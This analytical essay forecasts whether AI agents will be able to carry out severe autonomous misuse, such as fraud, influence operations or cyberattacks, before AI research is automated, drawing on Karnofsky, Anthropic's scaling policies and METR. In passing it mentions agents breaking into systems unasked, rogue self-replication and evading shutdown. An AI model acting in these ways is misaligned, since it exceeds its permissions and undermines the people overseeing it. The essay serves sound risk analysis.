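# Do Dangerous Autonomous Misuse Capabilities Arrive Only After AI Research Is Automated?

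## What counts as autonomous misuse, AI research automation and a warning shot

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents already write programs and run experiments, and nothing in their design restricts them to lawful goals. AI forecasters have asked when agents will be able to run a large harmful operation by themselves, such as a coordinated influence campaign or a market manipulation scheme, and when they will be able to take over the work of the researchers and engineers who improve AI.

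Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated before AI becomes capable of dangerous autonomous misuse. They reason that the two have a shared bottleneck, meaning that the lack of the same ability, or set of abilities, holds back both, and that AI companies will apply those abilities to their own research before anyone else can use them for harm. If so, the world may see no serious misuse early enough to learn from it.

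The order matters most to anyone who plans to wait for evidence of harm. Waiting is sometimes reasonable with fraud, for example, because early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection and so keep the losses from growing very large (Karnofsky, 2024, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*). But that kind of learning takes time, and automated research might not leave much of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI research by AI could speed up progress until every other threat on its list develops "very quickly". Whether misuse or automation arrives first depends a good deal on how each is defined.

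### AI agents and time horizons

An AI model by itself only produces output in response to input. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action so that the model can choose the next one. Small errors accumulate over a long chain of actions, so much of the debate is about how long a task an agent can complete.

The usual measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits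 a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With β at 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have an 80% chance at a two-hour task and a 20% chance at a 32-hour one.

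An eight-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works alone, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. By the same logic, sending a million fraudulent emails is a short task, while running a disguised political campaign for three months and changing course as opponents respond is probably a long one.

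The estimates are also rough, as one of the method's main authors cautions (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. This is an example of uneven capabilities, where a model is far better at some kinds of task than at others that people find equally hard. A 50% success rate is too low for delegating work where failure has serious consequences or is hard to detect, and some work needs 98% or more.

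Time horizons are limited evidence about misuse because METR's tasks are mostly technical, self-contained and automatically gradable. The tasks are more like AI research and parts of a cyberattack than like deceiving a population or a market.

### How much of the work, and how much damage

Autonomous misuse is harm that a person sets in motion and AI agents then plan and carry out with little or no human direction. The AI's share of the work is a matter of degree. Take an influence operation, a coordinated and usually disguised effort to change what a population believes or does. At the low end, the organiser asks a model which arguments would move a certain group of voters, then writes and posts the material himself. Further up, he tells agents to open accounts, write posts and reply to critics, but still picks the targets, reviews the results and decides what to do when a platform closes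 the accounts. At the top, he states an aim and supplies money, and the agents do everything else, including recovering from setbacks.

Misuse is autonomous in the full sense only when an AI runs the whole operation. A fair test for borderline cases is whether the operation would continue if the person walked away after giving the first instruction. If it would stall within a day, a person was still running it.

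Uplift is the extra success a person has at a harmful task because an AI advises them, while the person still does the work. Uplift can be deadly even when the AI does only a small share of the work.

Damage therefore needs its own scale, and Karnofsky offers usable bands for severe damage. In writing about "tripwires", AI capabilities that should trigger costly precautions agreed in advance, he looked for threats with either a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion or a nontrivial likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. He doesn't quantify "substantial" or "nontrivial", and he calls the damage estimates behind his list informal. (He also discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.) The bands are useful mainly for ruling out smaller harms. A scam that empties a few hundred bank accounts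 may be informative, but its damage falls far below either band.

The natural comparison is NotPetya, malicious software that the Russian military released in June 2017. It spread from a Ukrainian software firm's servers to companies around the world. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and the White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. The usual figure for total losses, which also comes from the White House, is $10 billion. That puts NotPetya at the edge of Karnofsky's lower band.

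Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected public estimates for 24 major cyber events since 1998. He accepts the $10 billion figure, about $13 billion in 2025 money, and sets aside outlying estimates of $3 billion and $57 billion. His numbers do not support the White House's superlative, because nine other events cost more in 2025 dollars. All nine happened between 2000 and 2008, and the largest cost roughly $73 billion. Those older figures are weak. Many come from popular articles or from a single consultancy that critics accused of spreading alarm, and Johansmeyer himself warns about their quality. None of the 24 events reaches $100 billion, so a cyberattack in the upper band would be unprecedented. Pandemics have gone far beyond that band, and Karnofsky cites losses in the trillions from COVID-19.

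Money is a poor measure of some harms. Karnofsky includes persuasion among his tripwires but concedes that he cannot readily put a monetary value on the manipulation of an election. An influence operation could do grave damage that an estimate of financial losses would miss.

### Degrees of research automation

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of the researchers and engineers who improve AI. It is partial while people still direct that work, and full when AI could replace them all. Saying that AI "does AI research" means little without the degree of automation, because partial automation ranges from a model that completes a line of code to a group of agents that design and run experiments while a few people choose the questions.

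Anthropic has published one of the more exact thresholds. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of two tests is satisfied.

Anthropic's models would pass the substitution test if they could fully replace its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model that could do all the work at four times the present cost would pass, but doing nine tenths of it would not be enough, even at almost no cost.

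The acceleration test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

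Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity. Anthropic's illustration starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81 because progress compounds. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's productivity and, generously, that algorithmic progress doubles in step, to 3 × 3 = 9 in the year. Computing power still grows only threefold, because more productive researchers don't speed up the construction of chip factories. The total is 9 × 3 = 27, a third of what the test requires, and the rate of progress has risen by half. The real effect would probably be smaller, since, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its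 pace.

The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken this to mean doubled researcher productivity, which it had not intended. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it would not count if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate stayed level or fell because other sources of progress were declining. The company wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

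This can change the answer to which came first. Agents could be doing most of the research at a leading company while both tests remained unmet. One person could then say that automation had arrived before any serious misuse, and another that it had not arrived at all, even if they agreed on all the facts.

### Ability, access, harm and recognition

Claims about what comes first often run together four different dates.

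A model acquires an ability during training, whether or not anyone notices. A malicious person can use that ability only if he has access to the model and can get past its safeguards. He might get access through an ordinary release, by stealing the model, or because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters without the developer's supervision. Causing harm also takes a motive, a plan and some luck. Other people then have to find the harm and work out what caused it, which can take months. The NotPetya attack came in June 2017, and the White House publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

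A company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as it has one, while a criminal has to wait for access. So even if both abilities appeared in the same model on the same day, research automation would tend to show its effects first, without misuse having to be the harder task. Developers partly control this lag through how quickly they release models and how well they guard them. A forecast that compares the ability to automate research with recognised harm from misuse therefore includes a delay only for misuse.

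A warning shot is a harmful event short of catastrophe that people notice, understand correctly and have time to act on. A near miss that its victims blame on a software fault does not qualify. An attack that everyone understands does not qualify either if something much worse happens a week later.

Meeting the definition of a warning shot also doesn't mean that anyone will act. In April 2017 someone leaked EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers. In May a ransomware worm called WannaCry used it to spread to as many as 10,000 machines an hour, disrupted Britain's National Health Service and caused losses of about $4 billion. Microsoft had released patches for many versions of Windows, but Columbia SIPA (2022) recounts that millions of systems still lacked them after the attack, and NotPetya used the same exploit in June. WannaCry counted as a warning shot because it was public,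 well understood and came at least a few weeks before NotPetya, but a large part of its audience ignored it.

### Hard cases

When a novice follows an AI model's advice to make a biological weapon, this is uplift rather than autonomous misuse, because the person obtains the materials and does the laboratory work. That is true even though the weapon could do more harm than any past cyberattack. Karnofsky also lists advising a nonexpert on such a weapon separately from automating AI research.

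The best direct evidence on this kind of uplift comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in. Half had only the internet, and the others also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group (P = 0.759). People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

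So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result does not prove that AI is no help. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants never had to join the steps into one project or obtain their own materials, and the models date from mid-2025. Even careful studies of what models can do will tend to describe the previous generation. One of the people who ran this trial noted in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was under way, and concluded that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows the need.

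Results look very different for tasks that need no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this finding with the laboratory trial, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This implies that in wholly digital misuse, the person may already be the weaker partner. People remain the bottleneck in operations that need manual work, and agents will not run those alone until something else can do that work.

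An outbreak caused by an AI-advised novice could well be a warning shot about AI in general, but it would be weak evidence about whether agents can run long operations by themselves, which is what the forecast about order concerns. Setting biological uplift apart for this reason can still look like a way to define away an awkward counterexample, and the distinction would be little comfort if such an outbreak happened next year. The risk is serious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in some future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

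A thief who directs a coding agent falls in the middle of the range. Suppose he chooses a company, tells the agent to find a way in, reads what it finds, and decides which files to steal and how much ransom to demand. The agent may have done most of the work, but the thief made the decisions the operation depended on, so this is execution under direction. It becomes autonomous misuse as the agent takes over those decisions, and an investigator may later find it hard to tell how many the agent made.

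The WannaCry worm was autonomous only in the everyday sense. It spread from one machine to the next without human direction, but it repeated a fixed procedure and had no AI model to form or revise a plan. A worm of that kind would count as autonomous misuse only if AI agents had planned and carried out the attack, or if the worm itself carried a model that chose targets and changed tactics as it spread. WannaCry also shows that very large damage does not require a long task at every step, because a short task that copies itself is enough once someone has built it.

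Finally, an agent may do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a system because that was the quickest way to finish a harmless assignment. This is usually called misalignment rather than misuse, because no person intended the harm, and Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Still, an agent that broke in without being asked could presumably also do so on someone's instructions. The incident is therefore good evidence about when the ability existed, the first of the four dates, but it is not evidence that a malicious person had access to it.

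## The argument that misuse comes later, premise by premise

People who expect AI to automate AI research before it can carry out severe misuse by itself rely on four premises and draw a conclusion from them:

1. Severe autonomous misuse needs AI that can stand in for a skilled team on a long, obstructed project.
2. AI research needs the same abilities.
3. AI research gets those abilities first.
4. Once AI has automated AI research, other dangerous abilities follow quickly.
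5. So misuse gives little or no early warning.

"Severe" here means at least $10 billion in damage, where Karnofsky's bands start, or comparable harm that money doesn't measure. Karnofsky is the main source for the argument, but the numbered list is a reconstruction. He asserts some of the steps outright, hedges others, and applies some to a narrower range of threats than the list does.

### What fails if a premise fails

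If the first premise is wrong, severe misuse requires much less than an AI that can replace a skilled team. An agent with one exceptional skill might be enough, or a mediocre agent that makes a great many attempts. Misuse could then arrive years before automated research, even if the other premises are true.

If the second premise is wrong, AI research and misuse have separate bottlenecks, and progress on one is poor evidence about progress on the other. An AI might be very good at research engineering but very bad at fraud, or the reverse. Misuse could still come later, but we would have no reason to count on it.

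The third premise is in tension with the second. If research and misuse needed exactly the same abilities, a model would gain both at once, and research could come first only because AI companies can use a new model before criminals get hold of it. Alternatively, the two could share a bottleneck, with misuse also needing something extra, such as the ability to deceive people who are on their guard or to carry on after a bank freezes the accounts. The difference would matter a good deal if someone stole a research-capable model. The thief could attempt severe misuse that same day if the abilities were identical, but would have to wait for a better model if misuse needed something extra.

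The fourth premise connects the order of events to the amount of warning. If AI automated AI research and progress continued at its usual pace, small misuse incidents might appear afterwards and larger ones years later. Governments could learn from the small ones, so the conclusion would be false even though AI research had been automated first.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on assuming that smaller or failed attacks will be too rare or too ambiguous to change anyone's mind. The premises concern severe misuse, but a warning shot can be small. An agent that isn't good enough for a $10 billion attack might botch one in public, or succeed at a $50 million one, and either might frighten people into acting.

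### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the argument is that no severe autonomous misuse will happen before AI has fully automated AI research. The weak version is that misuse could come first, but the two will arrive too close together for anyone to use the warning.

Let M be the date of the first severe autonomous misuse, A the date of full automation, and R the time people need to notice the misuse, understand it and respond. The two versions are then

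strong: M > A

weak: A − M < R

The strong version implies the weak one, because A − M is negative whenever misuse comes after automation. The reverse doesn't hold. If a response takes 18 months, a severe attack nine months before full automation would refute the strong version but not the weak one. An attack four years before automation would refute both.

A single clear case could therefore settle the strong version. The weak version is harder to test because its defenders can always say that the world needed longer to respond, so any test of it should fix R in advance. R shouldn't be tiny, since many organisations still hadn't installed an existing patch when NotPetya struck, weeks after WannaCry.

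The two versions also depend on different premises. The strong version needs the first three to hold almost without exception, since a single unusually capable hacking model could make dangerous misuse possible before automation. The weak version could still hold if misuse came a few months before automation, but it depends heavily on the fourth premise. If progress did not speed up after automation, people could keep using the time after A to respond.

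### How Karnofsky came to the argument

In his 2024 paper on tripwires, Karnofsky described AI research as a possible early indicator of research ability in general. He saw "some reason to think" that AI would become capable of AI research before other kinds of research, since developers would be working hard on it, experiments give quick results, and little of the work is physical. This is the nearest he comes to the third premise, but he was comparing AI research with fields such as robotics and surveillance, and the comparison with misuse is a reconstruction of the argument rather than his own claim. Only the developers' priorities clearly favour AI research over online crime, because hackers also learn quickly whether an exploit works and do little physical work.

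The paper also contains the closest thing to the second premise. Karnofsky suggested that success at AI research could indicate "general problem-solving, troubleshooting, and coordination abilities", and that this would help in assessing the danger if AI that could automate large, ambitious projects were in the wrong hands. But an indicator is weaker evidence than a shared set of abilities would be. Marks in mathematics indicate marks in physics, yet plenty of people are good at only one. Karnofsky left some dangers off his list when another tripwire seemed a good proxy for them, but he kept separate tripwires for cyberattack and persuasion, so he evidently did not think in 2024 that a test of research ability would cover everything.

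The first premise comes from a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky and several colleagues had tried to construct scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as water plants. The scenarios they found were theoretical and required the AI to do the work of a whole team of people with many different skills. He tentatively guessed that the world would have "bigger fish to fry" once AI was that capable.

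That remark is hedged and covers only one kind of attack. Karnofsky added that most of his reasons for worrying less about cyberattacks don't apply to biological weapons. He also doubts that AI persuasion is a major threat, but his reason is that extra effort has rarely changed many votes, which is unrelated to whether the work takes a team. Applying the first premise to influence operations or market manipulation is therefore also a reconstruction. The premise may well hold there, but Karnofsky's work on infrastructure attacks is not evidence that it does.

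He is much more direct about the fourth premise. In the interview he said that an AI that could do AI research, even if it were good at nothing else, would have a significant chance of setting off extremely fast progress. All the other threats, he said, would then come "onto the table really fast", with no time to react.

Karnofsky's reasoning starts from the number of researchers. In 2024 he estimated that the top teams at leading companies each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers, and thought that AI able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. In the interview he imagined a company that hires a million fast-working copies of its best few dozen researchers but gets no new chips. Sceptics expect this to change little, because running experiments and training models would still take computing power. Karnofsky thinks chips can't be the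 only constraint, because AI companies already pay enormous sums for top researchers. He also thinks a company with plenty of talent and few chips would reorganise around improvements that don't need long training runs.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a different objection. The number of human researchers has grown greatly over the last 50 years, yet technological progress seems to have slowed in many respects, probably because the remaining problems are harder. More AI researchers might run into the same difficulty.

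Karnofsky is sure that progress would accelerate, but he gives only even odds that the six to twelve months after full automation would bring as much progress as several earlier years. So even someone who fully accepts his other three premises has reason to be unsure of the conclusion. A smaller speed-up might still leave too little time to respond, so the chance of no useful warning could be higher than one half.

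Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, has made a similar case for the fourth premise. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, recorded in October 2025, she argued that we may be approaching a period in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates dramatically, and that society needs better early warning systems. Her view is not fully independent of Karnofsky's, because she was then an adviser at Coefficient Giving, the funder he co-founded as Open Philanthropy. Cotra has also observed that people who expect a larger acceleration in research from AI tend to think AI is more dangerous. If so, many disputes about whether misuse will come with warning may really be about the pace of progress after automation.

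Karnofsky does not go as far as the conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours that AI research is the most likely warning sign we will get of general research ability, so he expects a warning to come from measuring what AI can do rather than from watching it do harm. Part of his reason is that AI companies try every day to get as much AI research as they can out of their models, so anyone with access to the results gets the experiment "for free". He knew of nobody making the same effort with robotics. This is a good reason to watch AI research closely, but it could also mislead people about the order in which abilities arrive. If they test one ability constantly and others only occasionally, they will tend to notice the constantly tested one earlier even when all of them arrive together.

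### Anthropic's policies and Karnofsky's part in them

Anthropic has linked research automation to other autonomous abilities in its policies since 2024, though the link has changed over time.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a threshold for models that could survive and spread by themselves. Anthropic planned to test whether a model could gather resources (by fraud, for instance), find its way around computer systems, carry out a coherent strategy and avoid being shut down. The test tasks would take a human expert two to eight hours. An agent would need very similar abilities for autonomous misuse.

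In October 2024 Anthropic decided that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. It kept the two-to-eight-hour range but now used it for a "checkpoint" made up of software engineering tasks. A model that could do a wide range of these tasks would be on the way both to automating AI research and to other worrying abilities, such as earning money and using it to run copies of itself in operations that are hard to shut down. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research, partly because automated AI research might be an early warning sign of automated research in other fields.

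The checkpoint is the best support in Anthropic's policies for the idea that automated AI research and dangerous misuse share a bottleneck. A model that can't do an afternoon's programming alone presumably can't replace a researcher or run a criminal enterprise, so Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the research threshold by showing that it fell short of the checkpoint. But passing it showed only that a model had cleared one obstacle common to both, and a model that can do one may still be unable to do the other. Anthropic also put cyberattacks on a separate list for continuing assessment and said that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it, so it did not treat the checkpoint as a test for every capability.

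Version 3.4, from July 2026, has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which it thinks probably suits current models best and is easier to assess. AI research stands in for other research, including weapons research, but Anthropic doesn't present it as a stand-in for fraud or influence operations. Anthropic also concentrates on AI research because it thinks automating it could bring on every other threat very quickly, and in saying so it asserts the fourth premise.

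Anthropic seems to take a similar view in its recommendations to the industry. For models that could help a novice make known chemical or biological weapons, it asks developers to show that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that reach the research threshold, developers should be able to show this for any user, including teams backed by a leading state. Anthropic apparently regards a model that can automate research as dangerous in almost anyone's hands. This fits the second premise, but the fourth could also explain it, because a state that stole such a model could use it to build more dangerous ones.

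These policies should not count as independent confirmation of Karnofsky's argument. He worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year later, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He led the development of version 3.0 of that policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also reports. He has a financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage.

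It isn't obvious which way this would bias him. Some of his views are convenient for a company that sells AI models, such as his doubt that harm from increased cybercrime could ever justify slowing AI down. But the danger he stresses most is automated AI research, which leading AI companies, including his own, are pursuing.

Karnofsky's most recent long statement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), is mainly a personal defence of the new policy, but it offers another reason to expect little warning. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long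 time in it. He now thinks that when a company first believes its systems are dangerous, it is unlikely to be able to convince anyone else soon.

This supports the conclusion without using any of the premises. Even if misuse became possible years before AI research was automated, the evidence might stay too ambiguous to prompt action. Refuting the argument that misuse comes later would therefore not show that the world will get a useful warning.

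### The case for expecting misuse first

People who expect misuse to come first mostly reject the first premise. They think someone could do great damage with AI that is much less capable than a skilled team.

One reason is that attackers can often succeed with crude tools when their targets are careless. Wiblin told Karnofsky that it wouldn't shock him if someone used AI to take down an electricity grid, because the people managing its security had been "asleep at the wheel". He expected others to improve their defences afterwards, and the total harm to be relatively small. Karnofsky agreed that attacks might become more frequent, though he doubted any single one would be catastrophic.

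The exchange weakens the conclusion, because a blackout that does limited harm and leads other operators to tighten their security is almost a textbook warning shot. The strong version would still hold, since the damage would probably not be severe, but misuse would have given a useful warning. Karnofsky's agreement suggests that he accepts much of this, at least for cyberattacks.

Another reason is the number of people who will try. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly commentary on AI, wrote in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* that defence beats offence in most cases, but that offence "is getting a lot more shots on goal". He wrote this in 2026, just after attackers compromised two pieces of software in quick succession.

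A little arithmetic shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose an operation has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole operation about 1.2% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20), which is useless to most employers. But if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and for 300 attempts at these odds it is about 97%. A criminal who doesn't mind failing, or a large number of criminals acting separately, could get results from agents that no company would trust with its work.

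The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the attackers' chances. Defenders who see the first few attempts can block the rest, and a failed attack may put the attacker in prison. Researchers can exploit repetition too, since a company can run 300 experiments and keep the one that worked, provided it can identify it. Repetition therefore favours misuse only where attackers lose little by failing and the same weakness stays open.

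Karnofsky's own writing most directly supports the objection that AI capabilities are uneven. A model might be far better than people at one dangerous skill but still a poor substitute for a team. Karnofsky allowed for this in 2024, when he gave finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities its own tripwire and said that this work arguably suits the strengths of language models. He noted that a damaging attack requires much more than an exploit. But he thought that if exploits like those behind NotPetya became far more common and defenders couldn't keep up, annual damage could plausibly reach tens of billions of dollars.

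Worms are the obvious way for one narrow skill to cause severe damage, because a worm needs little management after its release. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI might find many powerful exploits, and that people who just want to cause mayhem could build these into worms. He gave this threat a low priority because friendly hackers could use the same AI to find the flaws and get them patched, especially if AI companies gave the hackers early access.

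Within a year, Anthropic faced a version of this problem. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, which it considered too powerful to release to the public because the model was in a "different league" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026). It also launched Project Glasswing, which used Mythos to find and fix flaws in critical open-source software, much as Karnofsky had proposed. Anthropic took these steps even though its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

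Mythos is good evidence that AI can become alarmingly good at one dangerous skill before AI research is automated. It is weaker evidence that severe autonomous misuse will come first, because finding a software flaw is only part of an attack and Anthropic did not release the model to the public. The argument that misuse comes first assumes that the other parts of an attack are easy or that a worm would make them unnecessary, while the argument that automated research comes first assumes that at least one of those parts is as hard as AI research.

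## Whether large-scale misuse needs the same abilities as AI research

The second premise, that AI research and severe autonomous misuse need the same abilities, is true of much of the work. Both are long projects that go wrong in unforeseen ways, and an agent that loses track of its plan after a day will fail at either. But a fraudster also has to open bank accounts under a false name, and a researcher has to judge which of many plausible ideas deserves a month of computing time. Which activity AI can carry out first depends on the order in which it gains these abilities.

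### What each activity demands

Take the whole job of AI research, from choosing a question to reporting a sound answer, and the whole job of running a months-long influence operation or a scheme to manipulate a market. Side by side, their demands look like this:

| Demand | AI research | Large-scale misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Long plans | Needed | Needed |
| Recovery from errors | Needed | Needed |
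| Coordination among agents | Needed | Needed |
| Judgement without quick feedback | Needed | Needed |
| Handling money and accounts | Minor, since the employer supplies both | Needed |
| Deceiving people | Not needed | Usually needed |
| Working against opponents who adapt | Rarely needed | Needed |
| Concealment and passing identity checks | Not needed | Needed |
| Research taste | Needed | Minor |
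| Large computing budget | Needed | Minor |

Agents are still bad at some of the skills that both large-scale misuse and AI research require. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but they misjudged what would count as an answer, stuck with failing approaches and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. An influence operation run that way would probably keep posting an unpopular message instead of changing it. Judgement is a particular weakness. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

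Both activities cost money, but a research agent spends its employer's money through existing accounts, while a criminal's agent has to obtain funds, move them and keep banks from freezing them. Part of the software for this is easy to get. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public tools that developers had made for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Two thirds were for software work. But tools that let an agent change things, rather than only read or analyse them, grew from 27% to 65% of use, and Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing area with potentially high stakes. The usage figures come from downloads, so they don't show what agents did with the tools. A tool that sends cryptocurrency also won't get an agent past a bank's identity check.

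The biggest difference between large-scale misuse and AI research is that misuse faces opponents. Experiments can mislead a researcher, but nobody changes them to stop him from learning the answer. Banks, social media platforms and security teams do change their defences, so a method that works one day may fail the next. They also hide information. A platform may stop showing an account's posts without telling its owner, so an agent could keep posting for weeks without knowing that nobody sees its posts.

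In research, taste is a sense of which questions are worth asking. A criminal needs less of it because he can copy schemes that have worked before, and he doesn't need a leading company's computing budget. Someone who stole a model capable of AI research could therefore try using it for fraud long before he could afford to build a better model with it.

The premise can now be put more exactly. Suppose AI gains the last of the shared abilities at date c, the last of the research-only abilities at date r, and the last of the misuse-only abilities at date m. Then

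research becomes possible at max(c, r)

misuse becomes possible at max(c, m)

Large-scale misuse and automated AI research become possible at the same time if the last ability AI acquires is one that both need. If the last is research taste, which only research needs, misuse becomes possible first, even if the two activities share nine abilities in ten; research becomes possible first if the last is concealment, which only misuse needs. The number of shared abilities therefore does little to determine which comes first. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes a similar point about automating AI research or the wider economy, where the date probably depends on progress in the last skills that AI acquires.

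Anthropic's old checkpoint was useful because a model that lacks an ability both activities require can do neither. METR reasoned similarly in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated trends in AI capabilities to put an upper limit on two risks together: automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control.

People can also supply abilities that AI agents lack. A human organiser can pass an identity check in an afternoon and leave everything else to his agents. The operation would fall slightly short of full autonomy but would do about as much harm. Researchers can similarly provide the judgement about which ideas to pursue when the rest of the research is automated. So abilities that only misuse or only AI research needs may delay full autonomy for much longer than they delay serious effects.

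### Whether AI abilities rise together

If one general ability determined performance at every task, the table would matter less, because a model good enough for research would be good at fraud too. The best evidence for a general ability like this comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A simple model of this kind is

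score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. This works well in practice, and a model's place on the index predicts its scores on individual benchmarks closely.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single factor fails to explain in benchmark scores. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation across 39 benchmarks, and its weights were all positive, as expected if a general ability lay behind the scores. Most of the remaining variation looked like noise, except for a second component of borderline statistical significance. This component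 gave positive weight to tasks where an agent operates software and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The post offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a developer who improves one underlying ability improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

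In a deep world, a model that could replace researchers would probably need little extra training to commit fraud. In a contingent world, someone has to pay for each ability to be developed. Legitimate customers don't pay for money laundering ability, so research ability would tend to come first. That isn't much of a safeguard, because customers do pay for abilities in advertising, sales, security testing and securities trading, each of which is close to something a criminal needs. Criminals could also train an open-weight model to do the rest.

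Other statistics are similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category (such as mathematics or coding) and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the other about 77% of the time. The small difference between categories suggests a general ability. But Epoch warns that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged five to eighteen because both increase with age.

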